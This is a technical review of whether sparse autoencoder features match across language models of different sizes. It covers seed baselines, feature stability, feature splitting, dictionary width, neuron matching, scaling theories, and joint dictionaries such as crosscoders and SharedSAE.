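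One way to look for features that combine simpler ones is to train a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the first SAE's decoder directions instead of on a model's activations. One meta-SAE represented 49,152 GPT-2 features using 2,304 simpler ones, about four per feature. An "Albert Einstein" feature, for example, broke down into parts related to science, famous people and Germany, among others. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time.

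But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. The remainder may be what makes the Einstein feature specific to Einstein. Two directions can also overlap because their concepts are related, even if neither is built from the other. The experiment is good evidence that many SAE features have common parts, but weaker evidence that those parts are the units the model uses.

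The colour example is still a serious problem for comparisons across sizes. If the small model's SAE learned six features and the large model's learned nine, a one-to-one comparison could find no matches even if both models represented colour and shape the same way.

### Reading a cross-size score against a baseline

The obvious remedy is to judge a match rate between models against the same-model baseline, the rate for two SAEs that differ only in their random seed. If m is the match rate between models and chance is the rate for unrelated dictionaries, then a simple relative score is

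$$\frac{m_{\text{cross}} - m_{\text{chance}}}{m_{\text{same}} - m_{\text{chance}}}$$

Suppose 38% of the features in a small model's dictionary have a match in a larger model's dictionary, 42% have a match in a second dictionary for the small model, and chance is near zero. The relative score is 38% divided by 42%, or about 0.90. Since 58% of the features have no match even in a second dictionary for the same model, the 62% with no match in the larger model's dictionary can't all be assumed missing from the larger model.

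Models of different sizes also have different baselines. Suppose both models have exactly the same features, and each training run finds each feature independently with some fixed probability. The expected number of matches between the models then can't exceed the geometric mean of the two same-model numbers:

$$N_{\text{cross}} \le \sqrt{N_{\text{small}}\,N_{\text{large}}}$$

For example, if two small-model dictionaries of 32,768 features each share 60% of their features (19,661), and two large-model dictionaries of 65,536 each share 40% (26,214), the limit is about 22,700 matches between a small dictionary and a large one. That is 69% of the small dictionary but only 35% of the large one, so the same result would look very different depending on which dictionary the search started from.

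Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) report this kind of baseline in *Towards Universality*, which compares Pythia-160m with Mamba-130m, a model without attention. For every Pythia feature, they searched all layers of Mamba for the feature with the most similar activations on a million tokens. They repeated the search with a second set of SAEs for the same Pythia model, and with a second Pythia model trained from a different seed. The table gives the average correlation of the best matches in each comparison.

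| SAEs compared with Pythia's | ReLU SAEs, small models | TopK SAEs, small models | Models with 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, new SAE seed | 0.806 | 0.726 | 0.878 |
| Pythia from another training run | 0.725 | 0.680 | 0.847 |
| Mamba | 0.681 | 0.643 | 0.792 |

With random dictionaries of the same size and sparsity as the ReLU SAEs, the average almost never exceeded 0.196. Relative to that chance level, the second Pythia model scores 0.87 and Mamba scores 0.80. Mamba's raw score is lower with TopK SAEs, but it is closer to its own baseline (0.083 below, compared with 0.125 with ReLU SAEs), so the lower score is no reason to think that Mamba and Pythia have less in common.

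The middle row is probably the best standard for judging the effect of size. Pythia-70m and Pythia-160m differ in width and depth, but they also started training from different random weights, so some of the difference between their dictionaries would appear even between two models of equal size. In the small models with ReLU SAEs, retraining Pythia lowered the average by 0.081, while switching to Mamba lowered it by only another 0.044. If researchers compared sizes using only the same-model baseline, they would attribute the effect of different starting weights to size. They can avoid this only in families with several training runs at one size.

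These averages also depend on the kinds of features in a dictionary. Wang and colleagues found that features for single tokens often had correlations near 1, while more abstract ones usually fell between 0.3 and 0.8. Two features can fire on the same theme but respond most strongly to different examples of it, which lowers their correlation. To allow for this, Wang and colleagues subtracted each feature's score with the second Pythia model from its score with Mamba. For more than 60% of features, the two scores differed by less than 0.05. They found no feature specific to one architecture. The same subtraction would help when comparing model sizes, where a fixed correlation cutoff could wrongly make abstract features look specific to one model.

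### Some features recur in almost every run

A low match rate could mean that every feature is somewhat unreliable, or that some are reliable and others aren't. To distinguish these possibilities, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2's residual stream in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. For each feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a feature whose decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its own.

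About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, while 10% reappeared in at most 5%. The average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, so about 75% of the features in one dictionary would be expected to match features in another. That is far above Paulo and Belrose's 42%, though the model, the location of the SAE, the dictionary width and the matching rule all differ. So a baseline from one setup can't simply be reused in another.

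The unstable features also seem to be less important. Gerasimov and colleagues removed features from the SAE's reconstruction and measured the damage. They removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones because the unstable ones fire less often. Even so, removing the stable features harmed both the reconstruction and GPT-2's next-token predictions much more. If this holds across model sizes, a match rate that counts every feature equally will understate how much of the important content two dictionaries share.

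The automatic explanations of stable and unstable features also differ. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of explanations for unstable features but only 11% for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% for unstable features and 32% for stable ones. This is a bit surprising because Wang and colleagues found the highest correlations among simple features. But that trend was weaker when they compared two SAEs for the same model, where single-token features had slightly lower correlations than those one step more complex.

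Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Few of the features were stable, although many still got good scores for their automatic explanations. A feature's stability is therefore a better sign that it reflects something the model learned than a convincing label is.

Lim and colleagues trained a classifier to predict which features are stable. Once trained, it can be applied to a single SAE. Its strongest predictor was neighbour crowding, the average cosine between a feature's decoder direction and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. For Pythia-70m, crowding alone scored 0.816 and all six of their statistics together scored 0.869, where 0.5 is chance. Firing frequency, which Song and colleagues had proposed as a good guide to consistency, scored only 0.610.

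Lim and colleagues found that crowded features were more stable, although they had expected the opposite because a crowded region seems to offer many alternative directions. The activations of matched features also agreed most closely in the most crowded regions, which suggests that crowded features weren't passing the cosine test just by matching neighbours of their true counterparts. After a random rotation of the other dictionary, crowding no longer predicted which features had the best matches, so the result isn't just a consequence of how the directions are packed.

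This could help with Qwen3 if researchers have only one dictionary per layer. But the share of stable features in Pythia-70m dropped from 64% with 64 active features per token to 3% with 256, partly because most features in the dictionaries with 256 had died. Lim and colleagues also gave every SAE the training data in the same order, which probably makes dictionaries agree more. Paulo and Belrose did the same, as did Gerasimov and colleagues. A baseline measured that way would be too demanding for SAEs trained on different text.

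### Subspaces can reproduce when features do not

Some unstable features may be different descriptions of the same thing. Suppose a model represents some property as a point in a plane. One SAE covers the plane with three features at 0°, 120° and 240°, and another uses 60°, 180° and 300°. Each feature is 60° from the nearest feature in the other SAE, which gives a cosine similarity of 0.5. A cutoff of 0.7 therefore finds no matches, even though both sets span the same plane.

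Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this effect in artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Twenty of the features lay in a single plane, and these reappeared only about a quarter of the time, while SAEs recovered the other 80 almost every time. In GPT-2, the unstable features were also concentrated in fewer dimensions than the stable ones. The main directions of this smaller space in one run described the unstable features in other runs well.

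The GPT-2 result is weaker than the result on artificial data. The unstable features had an effective dimension of about 450 to 500, which is 59–65% of GPT-2's width of 768. Agreement on so large a space is weak evidence about any particular feature. Every SAE was also fitted to the same activations, so some agreement on the main directions is unsurprising. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that their artificial data shows only that this mechanism could cause instability, not that it causes all of it.

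Comparing subspaces could still help between model sizes, because it would match two dictionaries that represent the same plane with different features. The comparison needs to use small groups of related features, such as those for month names, because comparing large subspaces may only show that the models' activations vary along similar directions overall.

### Training choices change the baseline

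The type of SAE has a large effect on stability. These are some of Gerasimov and colleagues' results for the same GPT-2 layer and dictionary width:

| SAE type | Active features per token | Explained variance | Reappear in at least 95% of runs | Reappear in at most 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 91 | 0.856 | 76% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 62% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 50% | 11.8% |
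| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 60% | 3.8% |

The ReLU SAE is the most stable, but it needs almost three times as many active features as the first TopK SAE to reach a slightly lower explained variance. JumpReLU gives a better compromise at high explained variance. The difference in stability helps explain why earlier studies found that over 90% of features matched between GPT-2 seeds. Paulo and Belrose note that those studies used ReLU SAEs with smaller dictionaries.

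Longer training doesn't remove the problem entirely. In the main TopK setup, the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. Gerasimov and colleagues had more success by pooling features from several runs, removing near-duplicates and starting a new SAE from the ones that reappeared most often. After brief further training, the new SAE reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary one and had more stable features. Their paper also cites proposals that need no pooling, such as tying features to examples in the data (Fel and colleagues) or training on text the model generated (Cho and colleagues).

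### The case for atomic features

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* challenges the sceptical view more directly. It assumes that each activation vector is a sum of a few features from a fixed "atomic" set, and proves that under certain conditions no other equally sparse set of the same size would fit. A dictionary too small to hold them all should recover the most common ones first. If p_i is the probability that feature i is active, and the features are numbered from most to least common, then a well-trained dictionary of size m recovers every feature for which

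$$p_i \ge C \sum_{j=m+1}^{M} p_j$$

M is the total number of atomic features and C is a constant. The sum is the combined frequency of the features that don't fit. On this theory, dictionaries should share the common features and differ in which rarer ones they include.

The theorem guarantees much less agreement than the experiments found. If frequencies fall as 1/i², the guaranteed number of features grows only with the square root of the dictionary's width m, so a dictionary sixteen times as wide is guaranteed to recover only four times as many features. The proof also requires the SAE to use the right number of active features, which nobody knows for a real model.

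The paper tests the theory with SAEs of 512 to 131,072 features, trained on two text-embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. It calls a feature persistent if it has a one-to-one match in every larger dictionary, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In dictionaries of 4,096 features, 73% were persistent for the Gemini model and 69% for Nemotron. Matching by activation correlation instead gave 60% and 66%.

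The paper also trained dictionaries of 16,384 features on different collections of text, including a split between datasets built from Wikipedia and the rest. Between 26% and 59% of features matched. As a control, it applied principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions along which the data varies most. At most 15% of those directions matched, and the median was 1%. Similar data alone therefore doesn't make every method find the same directions. But principal components are a weak control, because a slight change in the data can rotate two directions that have nearly equal variance. The SAE result would also be less impressive if the dictionaries had started from the same random weights.

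These findings are compatible with Paulo and Belrose's. A small dictionary may contain mostly common features that persist, while a wide one adds many rare features that depend on the seed. This would explain why overlap falls with width. However, nobody has shown that the persistent features in embedding models behave like those in a residual stream.

The paper also compared the two embedding models, which have different widths. Only about 11,000 of the 131,072 features in each dictionary (8%) matched at a correlation threshold of 0.7. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 raised the match rate to 21%. These figures are hard to interpret without the match rate for two dictionaries of that size trained on the same model.

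### What instability rules out

Instability mainly undermines claims that a feature is missing. Comparing a single dictionary from each model can't establish that Qwen3-8B has a feature that Qwen3-1.7B lacks, however clear the feature's label. The raw share of matched features can't measure how much two models have in common either. A match well above chance is still good evidence that a feature is shared, because random variation between SAEs tends to hide shared features rather than create false matches.

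Researchers can still test whether features are missing by training several SAEs on each model and focusing on the stable features. Suppose a feature appears in at least 95% of the small model's dictionaries, and would appear just as reliably in the large model's dictionaries if that model had it. Three independent dictionaries for the large model would then all miss it with a probability of at most 0.05³, or about 1 in 8,000. Among 17,000 such features, only about two should be missing from all three by chance.

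If hundreds of features were missing, random seeds would no longer be a plausible explanation. The larger model might lack them, or its SAEs might divide them into narrower ones.

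## Whether larger models add features or divide existing ones

If researchers compared Qwen3-1.7B with Qwen3-8B using several dictionaries for each, trained from different random seeds, some of the larger model's features would probably still have no match in the smaller model. Such a feature might represent a concept the smaller model lacks, or a narrower version of one it has, such as "April" where the smaller model has one feature for all month names. It's also possible that both models represent the concept, but only the larger model's dictionary was wide enough to include it.

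Researchers can tell these explanations apart by searching for matches in both directions, then training a wider dictionary on the smaller model and searching again.

| Explanation | Small model's features, searching in the large model | Large model's features, searching in the small model | After widening the small model's dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| New concept | They keep their matches | The new feature has no match, even a partial one | Still no match |
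| Narrower version | The broad feature matches a sum of narrow ones better than any single one | Each narrow feature fires almost only where the broad one does | Still only the broad feature |
| Wider dictionary | Either of the patterns above | Either of the patterns above | The missing feature appears |

A wider dictionary can also add features or divide existing ones, so matching features across models can't by itself rule out dictionary width as the cause. Dictionary width probably explains differences in month features. Lan and colleagues found 32 features for month names in Pythia-70m, the smallest model in its family. If an SAE for a larger model had only one feature for all the months, the likely cause would be its narrow dictionary.

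### One broad feature and several narrow ones

Researchers call the replacement of one broad feature by several narrower ones feature splitting. It makes one-to-one matching misleading. Take the six tokens "March was wet April brought spring" again, where the small model's month feature has activations (3, 0, 0, 2, 0, 0), and suppose the large model has separate features for March and April:

| Large-model feature | Activations | Correlation with the month feature |
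|---|---|---|
| March | (5, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 0.80 |
| April | (0, 0, 0, 4, 0, 0) | 0.43 |
| Sum of the two | (5, 0, 0, 4, 0, 0) | 0.99 |

With a cutoff of 0.7, the month feature matches the March feature, and the April feature counts as unique to the large model. Yet the two narrow features together fire almost exactly as the month feature does, so one-to-one matching understates what the models share. Anyone who copied a label from one matched feature to the other would also get it wrong, since "months" and "March" mean different things. If the large model had a separate feature for each of the twelve months, each correlation would be only about 0.29, as calculated earlier, and even the March match would disappear.

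The narrow features can be added together to give the broad month feature, but scaling the month feature cannot make it fire on "April" and stay off on "March".

Nobody knows in advance which features to combine. A regression could choose them, but the *Qwen-Scope* dictionary for Qwen3-8B has 65,536 features, and a regression on that many could fit almost any pattern in a sample of 30,000 tokens. The combination counts as evidence of splitting only if it also predicts the broad feature on new text.

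A simpler test asks how many of the narrow feature's tokens also activate the broad one. If T_b is the set of tokens on which the broad feature fires and T_n is the set for the narrow one, this share is

$$\frac{|T_b \cap T_n|}{|T_n|}$$

This measure is 1 for both March and April in the month example. Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) used it in *Features have life history. And we should care* to link features in different layers of one model. A feature that fires on half of all tokens would fire on about half of any other feature's tokens by chance, so they also required linked features to fire together at more than twice the chance rate. Even so, 99.6% of the links in the hierarchy they studied joined features with overlapping contexts rather than strictly nested sets of tokens. Real splits are therefore unlikely to be as clean as the month example.

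Stecher and colleagues also counted the broad features that stayed stable through most of training, and found 51 in Pythia-160M and 49 in Pythia-410M. The similar counts are consistent with larger models mostly adding narrow features. But they didn't match the features across the two models, so the two sets may differ. They also ignored any feature that fired on less than 0.5% of tokens. That threshold is roughly eight to ten times the average firing rate in their dictionaries, so it excluded most of the rare features in which a larger model is most likely to differ.

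### What a wider dictionary adds by itself

Changing the dictionary size can change the features found, even when the model stays the same. When Bussmann and Leask doubled a GPT-2 small dictionary from 768 to 1,536 features, 43% of the features in the larger dictionary had no close counterpart in the smaller one.

On text that activated the "make sure" feature, which is in the wider dictionary but has no match in the narrower one, reconstruction error was higher than on other text by 0.29 for the wider dictionary and 0.59 for the narrower one. Adding all the unmatched features to the narrower dictionary cut its error by almost 10%, so the narrower dictionary had missed information that was already in GPT-2 small.

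Widening the dictionary also splits features. In the discussion under their post, Bussmann and Leask describe a weekday feature in the dictionary of 768 that becomes separate features for Monday, Tuesday and so on in the dictionary of 49,152. The weekday feature's direction is close to the average of the individual days' directions.

Whether extra features go to new concepts or finer divisions depends on which reduces the training loss more. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat this as a problem of dividing a budget. Suppose concept i appears in a share p_i of activations, and the SAE spends n_i of its N features on it. The SAE then minimises

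$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i) \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \sum_i n_i = N$$

L_i is the remaining loss on concept i. If one feature is enough for each concept, the best choice is to cover the N most common concepts, and widening the dictionary adds rarer ones in order of frequency.

Some concepts can use more than one feature. If a model arranges something in a circle, as several models do with the months, an SAE can keep reducing its loss slightly by covering the circle with narrower and narrower features. Suppose frequencies fall as i^−(1+α), and the loss on each concept falls as n^−β. When β is less than α, the number of concepts that the SAE covers grows only as

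$$D(N) \propto N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, doubling the dictionary increases the number of concepts by only 66%, and the remaining features subdivide common concepts. In one simulation, one such concept took up so much of a 100-million-feature dictionary that the SAE covered only 3 million concepts. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath don't know whether real SAEs behave this way. When they trained SAEs on artificial circles and spheres whose points varied in distance from the centre, extra features soon stopped helping. If real concepts have that shape, excessive splitting may not be a serious problem.

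Both effects make it hard to interpret a result by Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *ScopeSAE*, who report that the number of interpretable features grows with model size. Their SAE doesn't use a fixed layer. For each token, it takes the activation from the layer that most influenced the model's prediction. They trained one on each of four instruction-tuned models, with wider dictionaries for the larger models (the last column is the count divided by the width):

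| Model | Dictionary width | Active features per token | Interpretable features | Share of dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 7,168 | 32 | 433 | 6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16,384 | 64 | 5,319 | 32% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28,672 | 128 | 13,229 | 46% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32,768 | 128 | 14,022 | 43% |

Zeng and colleagues conclude that larger models contain more factors for an SAE to find. Dictionary width can't fully explain the difference in feature counts, since the Qwen2.5-7B dictionary is only four times as wide as the 0.5B dictionary but has about thirty times as many interpretable features. But the counting rule may explain much of the remaining difference. It counts a feature as interpretable if its activation exceeds 15 in at least four contexts, without checking whether anyone can interpret it. Almost every feature in the 0.5B dictionary fires at some point, so most of them failed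 this test because their activations never exceeded 15 or did so in fewer than four contexts.

A threshold of 15 is also not equally strict across models. The method rescales each activation vector to a length equal to the square root of the hidden size, which is about 30 for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 60 for Qwen2.5-7B. If decoder directions have length 1, as they usually do, a feature has to contribute half the vector's length to count in the smaller model but only a quarter in the larger one. However, the 7B dictionary splits each vector among four times as many active features, which makes the threshold harder for each feature to reach, so the size of the bias is unclear.

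Without the 0.5B model, the trend is much weaker. Between the two Llama models, the count grows 2.6 times while the dictionary doubles. Zeng and colleagues didn't match features between models, so we can't tell from the counts alone whether the additional features represent new concepts or narrower versions of old ones.

### Structural and semantic features

Testing which kinds of feature transfer between models shows more directly what changes with size. Chen and colleagues separated structural features, which respond to the form of a sentence, from semantic ones, which respond to its content. They took sentences from a large body of text and had the language model Gemma-2-9B-it rewrite each one five times. They prompted it to keep the grammar, punctuation and function words such as "the" and "and", and to replace the other words with unrelated ones. For example, "I bought apples, bananas,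 and pears" could become "John fostered cats, dogs, and fish".

They classified features using only the smaller model, running all six versions through it and recording which SAE features fired anywhere in each. Features that fired consistently across the versions counted as structural, and the rest as semantic. For example, a feature for the last comma in a list fires in both example sentences, while a feature for food fires only in the original.

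Chen and colleagues then used a stitch to transfer the dictionary from GPT-2 small to GPT-2 medium. For each feature, they computed the attribution correlation, which compares the feature's direct effect on next-token prediction in the two models. Structural features tended to transfer fairly well. Semantic features varied more, making up most of both the best and the worst transfers. The pattern was broadly similar for Pythia and Gemma-2.

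They propose that larger models keep much the same space for the basic structure of language and use most of their extra dimensions for increasingly specific meanings. They also mention a less interesting possibility. Structural features fire more often, so they account for more of the variation in the activations, and preserving them reduces the stitch's training loss more. Semantic features range from common topics to very rare ones, so the stitch could learn some of their directions well and others barely at all. That would produce the same divided pattern even if both models had all the features. Comparing structural and semantic features that fire equally often would help separate the two explanations.

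The classification is also rough. Chen and colleagues point out that a feature that fires only on "But" counts as structural because the rewriting keeps function words. Some rewrites also keep the meaning. In one example about a promo code, all five still mention a code or coupon, so a feature for discount codes would look structural. The leftover category, "semantic", includes features that fire unreliably and one for words ending in "-bility". Unreliable features would probably transfer badly whatever they represented.

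The experiment also starts from the smaller model's dictionary, so it can't detect features that only GPT-2 medium has. The semantic features that failed to transfer came from the smaller model, and they should have transferred if larger models only added to what smaller ones have.

Splitting might explain some of the failures, but probably not most of them. If the larger model's directions for individual days averaged to something like a weekday direction, as they do in GPT-2 small's dictionaries, a linear map could send the broad weekday feature to that average. The feature would then transfer even if the larger model's SAE had only separate features for each day. A stitch should therefore be less sensitive to splitting than one-to-one matching is.

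### Matched neurons from 100 million to 30 billion parameters

*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) covers the widest range of model sizes, but it studies the language models' own neurons rather than SAE features. It compares hidden neurons in the feedforward layers of Pythia, GPT-2, Meta's OPT models and Qwen2.5. For each pair of models, the researchers correlated neurons' activations on about 10 million tokens, and matched two neurons if each was the other's most highly correlated partner.

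Each comparison used models of about the same size from different families, such as Pythia-6.9B and OPT-6.7B. The study therefore shows how much independently trained models have in common at each size, but it doesn't test whether a small model's neurons reappear in a larger model from the same family.

The number of matches grew as a power of the number of neurons, with exponents between about 0.5 and 0.7. The models ranged from about 40,000 to 2 million neurons. Across that range, these exponents imply 7 to 15 times as many matches, while the share of neurons with a match falls to between a seventh and a third of its starting value. The trend disappeared when Dravid and colleagues shuffled the token positions in one model, which left only 20 to 100 matches at any size. Untrained models also had few matches and no trend.

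A falling share of matched neurons doesn't mean a falling share of matched features. Dravid and colleagues explain the trend with a model in which a network has more features than neurons. The importance of the feature ranked r falls as r^−β, and the network divides a limited amount of clean representation among its features:

$$\max_{s_r \ge 0}\ \sum_r r^{-\beta}\log(1+s_r) \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \sum_r s_r \le \kappa N$$

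Here s_r measures how well a single neuron isolates feature r, N is the number of neurons and κ is a constant. In the solution, the number of features each isolated by its own neuron grows as N^(1/β), so the measured exponents correspond to β between about 1.4 and 2. All other features are in superposition. Two models could share many of these features but mix them differently, so their neurons wouldn't match. SAEs are meant to separate such mixtures, so the share of matched SAE features could stay constant or rise as models grow.

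The matched neurons also became more specialised as model size increased. Dravid and colleagues took the 20 passages that most strongly activated each matched neuron in Pythia and compared their subjects with the overall mix of text. In larger models, more of these passages were code and maths, and fewer were general prose and conversation. Every Pythia model was trained on the same text, so differences in training data can't explain the shift. Unmatched neurons showed no similar change.

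One matched neuron in Pythia-6.9B picked out JavaScript functions from a collection of code in several languages with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.98. An unmatched neuron that also fired on JavaScript scored 0.09 and seemed to respond to web code more generally. If a smaller Pythia model has no JavaScript neuron, neuron matching can't show whether the model lacks the concept, doesn't separate it from other web code, or represents it clearly in a direction spread over many neurons.

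### The theory that larger models add rarer skills

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, offer a theory of why larger models would have features that smaller ones lack. They suppose that a language model's knowledge consists of separate skills, which they call quanta, and that a model learns the most frequently used ones first. If the frequency of the k-th skill falls as k^−(1+α), a model that has learned the first n skills has an avoidable loss of about

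$$\sum_{k>n} k^{-(1+\alpha)} \approx \frac{n^{-\alpha}}{\alpha}$$

up to a constant factor. As *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) summarises the theory, each skill takes a fixed number of parameters, so n is proportional to model size. The loss then falls as a power of size, as it does in practice.

If skills correspond to features, the theory predicts that all of the smaller model's features will reappear in the larger one, and that the larger model's extra features will be rarer. Qwen3-8B has nearly five times as many parameters as Qwen3-1.7B, so the smaller model's skills would make up only about a fifth of the larger model's. They would be the most common fifth, so a score that weighted features by how often they fire would show much more overlap than a simple count of features.

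That prediction assumes that the number of parameters limits what a model learns. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) summarises a version in which a model can learn a skill only if the skill comes up often enough in its training text. If the text limits both models, they learn the same skills despite their different sizes.

Michaud and colleagues confirmed the predicted scaling on toy datasets. They also used a language model's gradients to group its predictions into skills, and tentatively found that the skills' frequencies roughly followed the predicted power law. According to *Physics of Skill Learning*, the theory accurately predicts the effect of model size but usually underestimates how fast the loss falls during training. That paper proposes a "Domino" model, in which learning one skill can trigger learning of the next, but doesn't claim that this model fully describes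 scaling either.

*Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites evidence from language-model checkpoints that models learn component tasks before the tasks that combine them. If larger models mainly add combinations of existing skills, many of their features with no match in smaller models would fire only where older, broader features already do. These features would look like narrower versions of the old ones even though the skills were new.

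Evidence from features and neurons only partly supports the theory. The shift of matched neurons towards code and maths fits it. The broad features that Stecher and colleagues tracked also fit it because they appeared early in training, with 73% of those in Pythia-160M and 59% of those in Pythia-410M present by step 1,000 of 143,000. But their early appearance is evidence about the order in which a single model learns features. The semantic features that Chen and colleagues couldn't transfer from GPT-2 small count against the prediction that larger models keep everything smaller ones have, unless the stitch caused the failure.

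The biggest difficulty is that SAEs can produce the predicted pattern themselves. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath point out that their budget model has the same form as the quantization model, with a wider dictionary in place of a larger network. They also cite a study of Claude 3 Sonnet in which SAEs learned features for concepts roughly in order of frequency. One would therefore expect Qwen3-8B's wider dictionary to have rarer features than Qwen3-1.7B's even if the two models had the same features.

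Next-token loss could help test whether a rare feature in Qwen3-8B reflects a skill that Qwen3-1.7B lacks, because the loss doesn't depend on an SAE's dictionary. If the smaller model lacks the skill, it should do worse on text where the feature fires than on equally difficult text elsewhere. If it does no worse, it probably has the skill too, and its SAE may have missed the feature.

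## Whether training one dictionary for several models finds shared features or creates them

Separately trained SAEs are hard to compare because each may miss features or split them in its own way. An alternative is a joint dictionary, a single set of features learned from several models at once. Each feature has the same index in every model, so features don't need to be matched afterward. However, training favors features that work for all the models, so a joint dictionary could make the models look more alike than they are.

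### How a crosscoder works

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced one kind of joint dictionary, the crosscoder, in a preliminary note from Anthropic. For a small model S and a large model L, a crosscoder encodes both activations together and reconstructs each one separately:

$$f = \sigma(W_S h_S + W_L h_L + b), \qquad \hat h_S = D_S f, \qquad \hat h_L = D_L f$$

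In a crosscoder for Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, a month feature would have one activation on each token but two decoder vectors, one for each model. Researchers usually call a feature shared if its two vectors have similar lengths, and specific to one model if its vector for the other is close to zero. They can't correlate the feature's activations across the models, because it has only one activation per token.

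A small example shows how this training can merge two different features. Suppose each of two models has a feature that is on for 10% of tokens, always with strength 1, and both features are on together for 5% of tokens. Their correlation is 0.44. The crosscoder can replace them with one feature whose activation is their sum and whose decoder directions have half the usual length. When both original features are on, this reconstructs them exactly. When only one is on, the reconstruction is off by 0.5 in each model, for a total squared error of 0.5. This happens on 10% of tokens, so the average squared error is 0.05.

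But merging also means the crosscoder needs one fewer active feature on 5% of tokens. If it uses the freed slot to represent something present with strength 1 in both models, the average error falls by 0.10. Merging therefore lowers the loss, and the merged feature looks perfectly shared.

The training loss can also create false differences. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, compared base models with their chat versions. When the crosscoder was trained with a penalty on the total size of the activations, many features wrongly appeared specific to the chat model. BatchTopK, which instead fixes the average number of active features, produced few such errors.

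Comparing a feature's two decoder directions doesn't settle whether it is really shared. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) trained a crosscoder on two independently trained models, a dense model and a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each token. Judged by decoder length, 18,940 features were shared, but for most of them the two directions had a cosine near zero. This could mean that the features aren't really shared, or that the two models' axes are unrelated, which would give the same result even for features both models have.

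### Letting one model select the features

A universal SAE can compute its features from a single model's activations. In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) trained one on three vision models. At each training step, they encoded one randomly chosen model's activations and trained the decoders to reconstruct all three models' activations from the resulting features. Features computed from a model's own activations explained 59–77% of the variance in those activations, compared with 25–45% for features computed from another model's.

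Thasarathan and colleagues see the positive scores between models as a sign of shared features. But their loss trains the decoders to achieve these scores, and any information about an image that both models encode would help. They also report that joint training finds shared representations that separate SAEs don't, though a sceptic would say that the joint training created them.

*SharedSAE* addresses this objection in much more detail and uses language models. It first aligns the models' tokens using the matching text windows described earlier. If one tokenizer treats "1989" as a single token while another splits it into "198" and "9", the method extends the shorter window until the two match. Extending a window is rarely necessary, since 93% of the windows contained one token in every model.

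Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but all share the same 32,768 feature indices. To select the active features, the method scales each model's vector of feature activations to length 1, adds the vectors, and keeps the 128 features with the highest totals. Every model then uses those 128 features with its own activation values.

Suppose there are three features and the method keeps one. Model A has activations (4, 3, 0) and model B has (0, 600, 800). After scaling, these become (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8), which add up to (0.8, 1.2, 0.8). The method therefore keeps the second feature, although it would keep the first for A alone and the third for B alone. Joint selection can thus produce agreement on a feature that would not be selected for either model separately. The scaling also matters, because without it Gemma-3 accounted for 93% of the total.

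The loss rewards each model's features for reconstructing the other models as well as its own:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_m E(x_m,\hat{x}_m) + \frac{\lambda}{N(N-1)}\sum_{m\neq m'} E(x_{m'},\hat{x}_{m\to m'})$$

Here E is the squared error divided by the squared length of the target, and x̂_{m→m′} is the reconstruction of model m′'s activations from model m's, after a correction for overall scale. With λ = 1, the two terms have equal weight. A small third term keeps features from dying. On half of the training steps, the activations of one randomly chosen model determine which features are used for all the models. This prepares the dictionary for use with a single model, when the other models' activations aren't available.

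### More agreement than one model has with itself

The SharedSAE team trained the dictionary on Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B, OLMo-2-1B and Gemma-3-1B. These models come from four families and are close in size, so the results aren't direct evidence about sharing across sizes. Their widths differ somewhat, with a hidden size of 1,152 for Gemma-3 and 2,048 for the rest.

When each model selected its own features, the shared dictionary explained 80.3% of the variance on average, 96.6% as much as the 83.1% explained by separate SAEs. The table compares how strongly features' activations correlated across models. For separately trained SAEs, it uses each feature's best match. It also includes SPARC, an earlier joint dictionary by Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues that adds the models' activations without balancing their influence.

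| Dictionaries compared | How features were selected | Median correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Separate SAEs for different models | Each SAE alone | 0.44 |
| Two SAEs for Qwen3-1.7B, different seeds | Each SAE alone | 0.770 |
| SharedSAE | All models jointly | 0.90 |
| SharedSAE | Each model alone | 0.785 |
| SPARC | All models jointly | 0.94 |
| SPARC | Each model alone | 0.00 |

The first two rows involve no joint training. Separate SAEs for different models reach only 57% of the same-model baseline, a much bigger gap than Wang and colleagues found between Pythia and Mamba. So separately trained dictionaries for unrelated models can differ a lot, and random seeds alone leave much of that difference unexplained.

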